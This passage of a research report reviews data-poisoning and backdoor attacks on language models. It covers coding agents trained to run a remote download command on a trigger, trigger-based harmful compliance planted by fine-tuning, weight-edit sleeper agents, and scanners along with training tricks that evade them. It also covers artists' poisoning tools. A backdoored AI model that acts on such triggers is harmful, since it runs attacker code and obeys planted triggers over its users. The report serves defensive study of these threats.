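| 50,000 | Rare | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | Rare | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 50,000 | Rare | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 2,500 | Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | 0.00% |
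| 250 | Ordinary | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0% | 0.00% |

With 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command in about 22 of 32,000 attempts, spread across 14 of 1,000 prompts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived. But the run with 20 times as many documents scored lower, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. A single run with a rate this close to zero isn't enough to establish how well the attack works at that dose.

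With the ordinary trigger, the more dangerous of the two, every low-dose run ended at 0%. Hu and colleagues did not train a 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 or 50,000 of these documents, so the strongest attack could begin to work in that model at any dose between 250 and 500,000 documents. A dose of 250 documents was enough for a gibberish backdoor but had no effect here with either trigger.

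#### What an outsider would have to do

Graf and colleagues estimate an inclusion probability of 0.13% for comments on web pages, which allows a rough calculation of the effort an attacker would need. To get 500,000 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to search about 385 million pages (500,000 / 0.0013) and post about 12.6 million comments, enough for roughly one in six of the pages with comment sections in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. Getting 2,500 documents in would mean searching about 1.9 million pages and posting about 63,000 comments. A determined spammer might manage the smaller campaign, but a backdoor planted with that many documents worked in only 0.07% of attempts when tested.

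These figures could be too low or too high. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, four times the length of the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation, so matching the larger dose in tokens would take about 50 million comments. Commercial corpora are also much larger than 100 billion tokens, and 0.1% of a 6-trillion-token corpus would be 30 million documents. Hu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the backdoor depends on the poisoned documents' share of the corpus or on their number.

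However, an attacker could also put changelogs and manuals on their own website or in a public code repository, where they would look more natural than in comments and each could fill a whole page. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how many such pages would reach a corpus. FineWeb's filters also let through more pages than the filters used for the 0.13% estimate.

### Whether larger models keep more

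In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models ended up with stronger backdoors. Graf and colleagues, however, found that planted preferences persisted less in larger models. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the preference shift in their smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest.

Earlier work doesn't settle whether backdoors last longer in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* found them most persistent in the largest models, but planted them by fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, larger models leaked more of their prompts, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size. The coding agent's backdoor survived slightly less well in the larger of two models, while the version designed to last survived slightly better in the larger one. Each measurement used only 100 test prompts, so neither difference is strong evidence.

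Part of the conflict comes from what each team measured. Graf and colleagues tested the same preference before and after fine-tuning, which shows how much of it a model keeps. Hu and colleagues have no useful baseline, because their pretrained models couldn't yet follow the agent's format. Their larger models may have scored higher at the end simply because they had initially learned the backdoor better.

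Hu and colleagues' scores after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning allow a partial check. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary-trigger backdoor kept 92% of its post-fine-tuning Pass@32 score in the smallest model, 93% in the middle one and all of it in the largest. The rare-trigger backdoor kept 68%, 59% and 80%. This is weak evidence that larger models retain backdoors better, given how much the results differ between seeds.

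However, measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the preference Graf and colleagues planted was also weaker at the end in larger models. This happened even though their larger models were trained on more poison, since the corpus grew with the model. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of poison.

#### Possible explanations

Whether planted behaviour survives may depend on whether it has a trigger. A preference between car makers affects how a model answers ordinary questions, which is what fine-tuning changes. A backdoor acts only when its trigger appears, and clean fine-tuning data never contains the trigger. If larger models are better both at learning from fine-tuning and at keeping different situations apart, they would lose the preference and keep the backdoor. Hu and colleagues similarly propose that larger models are better at retaining a rare association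 through post-training, but this mostly restates their result.

The form of the poison could also matter. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts thousands of times, while Hu and colleagues used half a million different documents. A larger model might memorise the repeated texts without learning a general opinion it could apply in a new format.

Another possibility is that the smaller agents retained the rule but couldn't carry it out. An agent counts as a success only if it writes a working command with the right web address, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters may get this wrong. If so, the rise in success with model size would partly reflect skill at writing commands.

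The post-training itself probably matters too. The preferences planted in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* survived, although each of the 100 comparisons received only about 1 million poisoned tokens, assuming an equal split. Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies and still lost most of the effect. Differences in the fine-tuning data, or in how long the models trained on it, might explain these results, which the amount of poison does not.

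The trend in Hu and colleagues' results is also less regular than they claim. They state that success rises with model size in every configuration, but with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, it was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and only 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model trained on 2.5 times as much data, so dilution may explain the difference, or one of the two runs may be unusual. Success was also higher for the smaller model with these 50,000 documents than for any of the three models of its size trained on 500,000 documents in a larger corpus.

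#### What would decide between them

In a more decisive experiment, researchers would plant a triggered command and an untriggered preference in the same set of models, write both as varied documents, and measure both in the same format before and after post-training. If the preference now lasted in the larger models, the repetition in Graf and colleagues' poison probably caused the earlier fading. If it still faded while the command survived, researchers could add a trigger to the preference to see whether that preserves it. They could also measure the probability each model assigns to the command, without requiring the model to write it out, to distinguish forgetting from lack of skill. Each condition would need several seeds, because results for one of Hu and colleagues' configurations ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

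The largest models remain untested. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, but this extrapolates from only three sizes. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check at the end which ones survived. Such a test would also cover midtraining, which many developers now use and which Hu and colleagues left out.

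### Checking what an agent does

Hu and colleagues argue that, because developers can't guarantee clean data, checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence. Their attack does nothing until the agent issues a command, so a defender can look for the command without knowing the trigger. They recommend sandboxes, minimal permissions, lists of allowed commands, human approval for risky operations and classifiers that screen each action. Screening the agent's input is less promising when the trigger is something ordinary, such as a normal file path, because an agent that can't read those isn't much use.

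Filtering the corpus may be more useful than the paper's argument implies, which is that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison because so little is required. In the paper's largest model, reducing the poison by 90% cut the rare-trigger attack from 20.0% to 0.8%. A filter that misses one poisoned document in ten could still be worth having, although the 1.7-billion-parameter model that reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents is a reason not to rely on it.

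*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also favours controls on actions, because the damage depends on what the surrounding software lets the agent do. An agent without permission to delete protected files can't delete them, whatever it learned in training. The paper recommends enforcing permissions independently of the model and keeping backups out of the agent's reach. Its review of the evidence up to 5 August 2026 found no public case of a dormant behaviour causing widespread destruction through the full sequence of steps the paper describes.

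Hu and colleagues didn't test any of these defences against their agents. Their attack should be relatively easy to stop, because it always uses the same kind of command and the same web address. A rule against running scripts from unknown addresses would block it. But many legitimate installers work the same way, so a person who has just asked the agent to set up a system might approve the command.

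Action checks would be less effective against a coding agent that inserts subtle security flaws into the programs it edits. Each action would look like a normal change to a file, and someone would have to review the code itself to find the flaw. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command, so it remains unclear from their work whether poisoned pretraining data can plant behaviour that adapts to its context in this way.

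## Poisoning fine-tuning data, human feedback and shared models

An attacker who can reach post-training data avoids much of this difficulty, because the poison doesn't have to get past web filters and there may be little later training to weaken it. But a fine-tuning dataset often holds only a few thousand examples, which the developer chooses privately, so publishing poisoned web pages is unlikely to work. The attacker is more likely to be someone who already helps produce the data or the model.

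In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) consider poisoning by contractors, annotators and dataset providers. Users could also poison a chatbot if its developer trains it on their ratings of its answers. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, the software company ServiceNow's account of its research on AI agents, describes how someone could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. An attacker may also publish a poisoned model for people to download.

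Outsiders do have one indirect route. Some developers train agents on recordings of another agent carrying out tasks on live websites. If an attacker hides an instruction on one of those sites (a prompt injection) and the recorded agent obeys it, the recording becomes a poisoned training example.

### Dozens of examples can be enough

Souly and colleagues' 250-document result comes from pretraining, but they also tested fine-tuning. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The training data combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing the trigger paired with harmful answers. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of ordinary instructions from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

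They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, both for this backdoor and for one that made the model switch languages. The Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. They also did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data.

The set-up somewhat favored the attacker. For every poisoned example, the data included a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger, which helps the model learn to distinguish the two cases. A developer's own safety data may supply those refusals, but if it doesn't, the attacker has to contribute them too, which doubles the number of examples. The poisoned examples were also spread randomly through the data, as they would be if the developer shuffled it before training.

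Tan and colleagues found that about 50 poisoned examples were enough for a related attack, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They describe the poisoning rate as below 1%, but 50 examples make up 5% of their smallest dataset and 0.5% of their largest.

Each poisoned example paired a harmful question and a trigger word with a one-word expression of agreement, and none included a harmful answer. When a new harmful question contained the trigger, the trained Llama models often agreed and then answered it, with success rates of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to agree but usually stopped there. The attack therefore depends on what the model does after it agrees, which the attacker doesn't control.

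By 2023, researchers had shown that small amounts of poisoned post-training data could be dangerous. Souly and colleagues report that Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attacked the feedback stage. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the choices to create a trigger that made the assistant comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. This route is less direct than writing the assistant's answers, because the poisoned choices must first change the reward model, whose scores then change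 the assistant.

### Larger models and the same poison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models learn bad behaviour more readily. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Every model saw the same data, so the comparison isolates the effect of model size better than the pretraining experiments, in which larger models also trained on more text.

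They scored each model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted its score before fine-tuning, and fitted the equation

increase in score = α + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters and α depends on the model family and the poisoning rate. The table converts their results after five passes through the data into the extra increase for a model ten times as large, taking the logarithm as natural. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

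| What the poison taught | Trigger | Extra increase for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | No | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to a politician | No | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code | Yes, a particular year | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The evidence is good for the two behaviours without a trigger but inconclusive for the backdoor. It fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. But model size may matter less than the design of the poison, as it did in *PoisonForge*.

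One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible. If Bowen and colleagues leave Gemma 2 out, all three trends become statistically significant after five passes, but this is a weak argument because they chose the family to exclude after seeing its results. They also suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, which would produce the reversed trend without making the larger ones especially safe. Every dataset was at least 0.5% poison, so the experiment can't show whether model size matters at the much lower rates typical of web poisoning.

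The same team tested four OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's automated checks blocked versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to answer harmful requests, as well as a politically biased version of GPT-4o mini. A biased version of GPT-4o passed the checks despite a bias score close to the maximum. Most of the four models didn't learn the insecure-code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini partly did when 2% of the data was poisoned. Checking a model after fine-tuning is evidently more useful against behaviour that the checker already tests for.

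### Microsoft's November 2026 research

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can hijack coding agents. The consequences they consider include remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. Microsoft labels the post as research. The post's summary describes what such poisoning can do but not whether the findings come from laboratory tests or real attacks, so it is not evidence that anyone has attacked a real company this way.

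Two days earlier, Microsoft had announced a different technique, Lazarus, which is easy to confuse with this work. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons can put a backdoor in a capable agent model. The method needs no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*), and so no poisoned data. It is a risk for people who download models from strangers. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen the technique in use. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits by examining the weights.

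Attackers have tried to spread malicious model files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites files on public model-sharing sites that ran hidden code as soon as someone loaded them. Those files contained conventional malware, which safer file formats and existing scanners address, but these defenses don't examine what a model has learned. *Model-as-a-Trojan* argues that nothing can detect a learned backdoor, because it looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample to this claim.

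### How a backdoor scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, the planted behaviour or whether the model has a backdoor.

The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. It prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then generates text under 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces parts of its fine-tuning data, and in the researchers' tests it reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this output and treats them as possible triggers.

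To test a candidate, it puts the string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs. The output becomes more predictable, it differs sharply from the output without the string, and the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The last sign concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, the scanner calculates

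average attention = (1 / (X(N − X))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that prompt token i pays to candidate token j, averaged over several layers. A low value is suspicious.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of triggers, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. Larger Llama models often responded to three tokens, while a Phi-4 model was less easily set off. The researchers saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily fragments set off its backdoor.

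AI News reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. There were 47 backdoored models in all, so apparently only six were used in the harder test, where the planted behaviour was writing insecure code. The scanner recovered working triggers for most of those.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, 13 tests would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05. The rate matters to anyone scanning a large public collection. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, scanning 1,000 models would raise about ten false alarms and find 0.88 backdoors on average. Most flagged models would be clean, but the scanner might still be worth running because someone could check each alarm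 with little effort by trying the suspected trigger.

All the backdoors in these tests came from fine-tuning, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an online service, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It hasn't been shown to work on poison from pretraining, where it would have to recover a few hundred poisoned documents from among billions.

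### Triggers that are ideas

A scanner that searches for recurring strings is weak against a trigger that is a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to that topic. The test used its own sampling settings and did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that the leaked text would often contain no useful candidates for the trigger.

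Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. In a study of triggers based on meaning, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the planted behaviour to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with deliberately simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE, uses another trigger of this kind, the codebase that a file comes from. The trigger comes from the victim's own work, as with Hu and colleagues' file paths.

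Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, compared search methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. Instead, these methods found strings that break a model's safety training in general, and finding such strings does little to show whether anyone has poisoned the model.

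A much simpler method, trying candidate triggers one by one and ranking them by success, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, along with about 24,000 random tokens. The test therefore shows that a defender can recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that they would think to try it. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts requires the model to generate 3.6 million answers. Testing every ordered pair of those tokens would require about 86 billion, and a list of tokens can't cover a trigger that is a topic. Most of the models were also trained on data that was 10% poisoned, a far higher rate than a careful attacker would need.

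Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They noticed that poisoned models tended to become easier to jailbreak in general, so a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak may deserve a closer look even if nobody can find a trigger.

### Attackers who prepare for the scan

Defenders can also search a model's weights for a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, using two small models. The method recovered no trigger tokens in 16 cases where the attacker had adapted the training to evade it. In the eight models where random noise disguised the altered weights, the backdoor still worked every time.

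However, the adaptation required control of the training process. A contractor who only supplies examples can't choose which weights the developer trains or add noise to them afterwards. Scans of this kind may therefore work better against a poisoned dataset than against a model from a dishonest publisher. Khilar did not test them on larger models, so they merit further investigation before anyone depends on them.

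### Reviewing contributed data

A firm that fine-tunes a model itself can inspect the fine-tuning data, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't. People can find 50 suspicious examples among 5,000 if they know what to look for.

Tan and colleagues argue that filters for harmful content would miss their attack because its answers are harmless. Its questions are harmful, but harmful questions are normal in safety training data. A reviewer who reads each question together with its answer should catch the attack fairly easily, since the correct response to a harmful request is a refusal and these answers agree instead.

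Searching for odd wording will miss a trigger that is an ordinary word. *SCOUT* (2025) demonstrates this with three attacks that use normal healthcare vocabulary. Its proposed defence measures how much each token pushes a model towards a particular classification, so a medical term with an implausibly strong influence stands out. This method is better suited to models that classify cases than to models that write long answers, which have no single output to measure against.

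Provenance records show who wrote each example and how it reached the dataset. They help against dishonest contributors, whereas hashes can only show that a file has changed since its release. Provenance is mainly useful after a poisoned example is discovered, when the developer can find and remove everything else from the same source. It also lets a developer limit how many examples any one contributor supplies. If an attack needs about 50 examples, a cap of 20 per person would force the attacker to recruit accomplices or open several accounts. There appear to be no published detection rates for these measures, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than tests.

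### Who is more exposed

Firms that fine-tune open models on small datasets from outside sources are more exposed to poisoned fine-tuning data than to web-scale poisoning. One contractor could write 50 poisoned examples in a day. By Graf and colleagues' estimates, getting 250 short comments into a corpus like Olmo 3's would take thousands of successful posts. The planted behaviour would then have to survive post-training. The two attacks plant different behaviour, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in effort is large. A small firm may also deploy its model right after fine-tuning, with no later stage that could weaken the backdoor.

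A firm's own tests may be falsely reassuring. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned a model for security work on a limited dataset. The resulting model seemed better but had acquired a significant bias. They use "poisoning" more broadly than usual, to include unintentional contamination. A firm that relies on such a model to sort security alerts has the same practical problem whether or not anyone caused it deliberately.

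People who download fine-tuned models from unknown publishers have to trust whoever did the training as well as the data. Scanning the weights helps them somewhat, and they have more to gain from it than a firm that can read its own dataset. Large AI companies are the main target for web poisoning because they pretrain on crawled text, but they also buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and that data can be poisoned too. A company that only uses their models through an online service can't inspect the data or scan the weights, so it depends on the provider to do both.

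One disadvantage for insiders is that they are easier to trace than people who poison the web. A contractor has signed an agreement and is named on invoices, so a developer who keeps good records may be able to work out who supplied the poisoned examples. Anonymous contributors to an open dataset don't face that deterrent.

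## Tools that artists and website owners use against AI training

Artists and website owners openly share tools that keep AI models from learning from their work, and some of these people want to make the models worse by poisoning their training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed a concrete action against AI. In these posts, Nightshade came up 465 times, Glaze 446 times and Poison Fountain 64 times.

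| Tool | What a crawler collects | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | An artist's pictures, slightly altered | A model trained on them can't copy the artist's style |
| Nightshade | Pictures, slightly altered | An image model learns the wrong meaning of a word |
| Nepenthes and Iocaine | Endless linked pages of generated text | The crawler wastes time and bandwidth |
| Poison Fountain | Text and code with deliberate errors | Models trained on it become less reliable |

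A team at the University of Chicago made Glaze and Nightshade. People had downloaded them almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, but download counts don't measure how many altered pictures are online.

### Altering what a model sees in a picture

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion doesn't learn from pixels directly. An encoder first turns each picture into a set of numbers, its features, and the model learns to connect these with the caption. Two pictures that look the same to a person can have very different features. In simplified form, Glaze and Nightshade take a picture x and look for an alteration δ that brings its features close to those of some other picture t:

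minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(t)‖, with δ too small for people to notice.

Here F is the encoder.

Glaze subtly alters an artist's pictures so that, to an image model, they appear to be in a different style. A charcoal portrait might look unchanged to a person but resemble an abstract painting to the model. People who want to imitate an artist usually fine-tune an existing model on a few of the artist's pictures. If the artist has altered those pictures with Glaze, the model learns the wrong style (*Glaze*, 2023). According to Glaze's website, the tool does little to protect styles that image models have already learned well, such as impressionism.

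Nightshade gives a picture of a dragon the features of a castle but leaves its caption unchanged. A model that trains on enough such pictures draws castles when someone asks for a dragon. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that image models train on billions of pictures, but typically only thousands of them concern any one concept. The poison competes only with those thousands. In their laboratory tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control what SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, drew for one prompt. Earlier attacks typically needed poison to make up nearly 20% of the training set.

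Nightshade's effect also spreads to related prompts. Ben Zhao, who leads the team, told Document Journal (2023) that poisoned images of dragons would affect "fantasy art" too. But a concept with more clean images takes more poisoned ones to corrupt, so "dog" should take more than "dragon". In this respect, Nightshade is more like a planted claim than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Removing the protection

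People started to get around Glaze soon after its release. In *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, Spawning reported bypassing it in less than an hour, though Spawning runs an opt-out scheme for artists that is an alternative to Glaze. An academic attack called IMPRESS followed in late 2023. Glaze's developers objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that the evaluation of IMPRESS relied on automated scores and that the attack worked poorly on contemporary artists' work.

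Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) addressed both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but did not test Nightshade. To imitate each artist's style, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures per artist. Paid annotators compared these imitations with images from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals. The success rate is the share of comparisons in which the annotator preferred the imitation made from protected art, so 50% means the protection made no difference and 0% means it always made the imitation worse.

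The best single method, "noisy upscaling", adds random noise to a picture and then has an AI upscaler redraw it. Its median success rate was above 40% for all three tools, and it worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). Glaze was weak even when the researchers did not try to remove it. With an ordinary fine-tuning script instead of the one Glaze's developers had used, the success rate was 30%, while the developers' evaluation implied at most 10%.

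Hönig and colleagues describe the best forgeries as indistinguishable from copies of unprotected art. That is slightly too strong for noisy upscaling alone, since annotators preferred the copy of the unprotected art about 57% of the time. The forgeries matched the copies only when the researchers tried four methods on each image and kept the best result, which gave the forger four attempts and the comparison model one. The annotators were not artists, and most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' limitations.

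Glaze's developers replied that they had confirmed the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2. They objected that the noise destroys detail in the original, especially in faces, textured work and high-contrast art, so the forger loses part of the style along with the protection. They later added that the researchers' code produced better pictures than their own reconstruction of the attack. They also released version 2.1, which resists noisy upscaling better. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a removal method on version 2.1 and reported promising results.

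The forger has the advantage over the artist because they can wait for a better removal method. An artist can protect a picture again with a newer version of the tool, but this doesn't change copies that other people have already saved. Removal has also become easier as general image models have improved. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used FLUX, a general image model, to remove protection and outperformed INSIGHT, a specialised method that had clean pictures to learn from.

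Nightshade's alterations are also easy to recognise. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to make pairs of original and altered pictures, then trained a network to estimate the alteration. Subtracting the estimate gives a usable picture. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images in their tests, with no false alarms, and it also worked on Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the ease of detection to the alterations being more regular than the pictures they are in, and explores less regular ones.

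An artist who only wants to be left out of the training data succeeds even if a developer detects a Nightshade image, as long as the developer throws it away, but gains nothing if the developer cleans the image and trains on it.

### Mazes and deliberate errors

Website owners use other tools, such as Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit released in January 2025. It slowly sends crawlers pages of nonsense, each of which links to more such pages. It generates the text with a Markov chain, which picks each word at random from those that followed the preceding words in a source text. Short stretches read normally, but the whole makes no sense. Iocaine, released the same month, produces titles, page descriptions and links, but no article.

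*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested how a tarpit affects a crawler by crawling a self-hosted copy of Iocaine and an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler ran out of pages on the ordinary site after 395 requests. Iocaine kept supplying about four new addresses per request, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped at 1,500 requests. A crawler that limits how many pages it takes from one site would waste far fewer requests, and the researchers could not observe what commercial crawlers do.

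Poison Fountain launched around the beginning of 2026. Participating website owners pass requests from AI crawlers to the project's server, which generates new text or code for each one. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on participating sites without their owners doing anything. The project looks more like one person's service with an audience than a mass movement, since the developer also wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community.

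The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three of them checked 322 by hand. They counted a response as defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated something false or had broken logic. Of the 164 code samples, 66.5% were defective, as were 69.6% of the 158 text samples. The checkers agreed almost perfectly. One code sample does the opposite of what it should when a value is present, and one text sample is a sports report that names a team that doesn't exist. The researchers did not check ordinary code in the same way, and it has bugs too, so the study doesn't show how much worse Poison Fountain's code is.

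### Why filters miss the errors

The researchers ran this output through copies of four public curation pipelines. StarCoder2, the pipeline for code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Of the hand-checked code it kept, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

StarCoder2's filters remove duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files that are mostly symbols. Swapping two branches of a program changes none of these properties. The result is still valid code, so detecting the mistake requires information about what the program is supposed to do.

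The text results vary much more:

| Source | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

Compared with real web pages that passed the language filter, Poison Fountain's text does about equally well under C4 and much worse under FineWeb. Of those pages, 46.8% survived C4 and 33.2% survived FineWeb. Poison Fountain's text does better than unfiltered web pages under both, but most of those pages aren't in English and fail for that reason.

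One rule accounts for 97.2% of the pipelines' removals of Poison Fountain's text. It rejects a page if too few of its words contain any letters, whether or not the content is correct. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. The rule rejects real documentation even more often. FineWeb kept only 0.3% of a sample of genuine documentation, compared with 1.6% of Poison Fountain's imitations.

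Filters trained to recognise good pages don't help much either, because confident, well-organised documentation looks valuable even when its facts are wrong. When the researchers applied DCLM's quality classifier on its own, it passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

The clearest evidence that formatting affects what passes FineWeb's filters comes from tests on nonsense text. 69.1% of pages from one blogger's home-made tarpit passed, about ten times the rate for Nepenthes. When the researchers rebuilt the tarpit's page layout around their own Markov text, 91.9% of pages passed. Removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs reduced this to 16.4%, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions.

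A filter that judges content would have to check facts and run code, which is expensive for billions of documents. The researchers asked six language models to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output. The best model's agreement with the human checkers was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. None of the six was among the leading models of late 2026, so stronger models might do better.

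### What has reached real training data

Common Crawl's crawls from January to June 2026 stored 564 distinct documents from the web addresses of three of these tools: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers counted only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, so the total excludes another 4,353 documents they found on two sites run by Iocaine's developer.

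All three disclosed addresses belonged to the tools' own developers. The researchers also checked one independent site that had installed Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of that site. The study therefore shows that crawlers collect this kind of material, but it does not show that Poison Fountain's volunteers have got any of it into Common Crawl.

The researchers also searched part of FineWeb's released corpus, more than 443 million documents, for pages from these tools. The two crawls that supplied those documents had captured 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze, and one of them was in the corpus, with a time stamp that matches Common Crawl's record to the second. In the filtering tests, 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages passed the researchers' copy of FineWeb's pipeline, and at that rate about one of the 36 would pass. The captures of Poison Fountain date from 2026, too late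 for this release of FineWeb, so its absence is not evidence of how well it passes the filters.

StarCoder2's code comes from public repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% survival rate for code applies only if somebody uploads Poison Fountain's code to a repository. A tool called Slopinator automates such uploads, but the study did not measure whether any have reached a corpus.

### Whether a model would get worse

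The researchers did not train models on the tools' output or test any company's private pipeline, so their work does not show whether Poison Fountain has damaged a model or could damage one.

Other experiments give some reason for doubt. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents all trained models to give the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's mistakes have nothing in common. Each defect the checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. Krestnikov's small models learned to prefer correct solutions over random errors, but not always over consistent ones. If code works the same way, many different mistakes would affect a model less than the same number of copies of one mistake.

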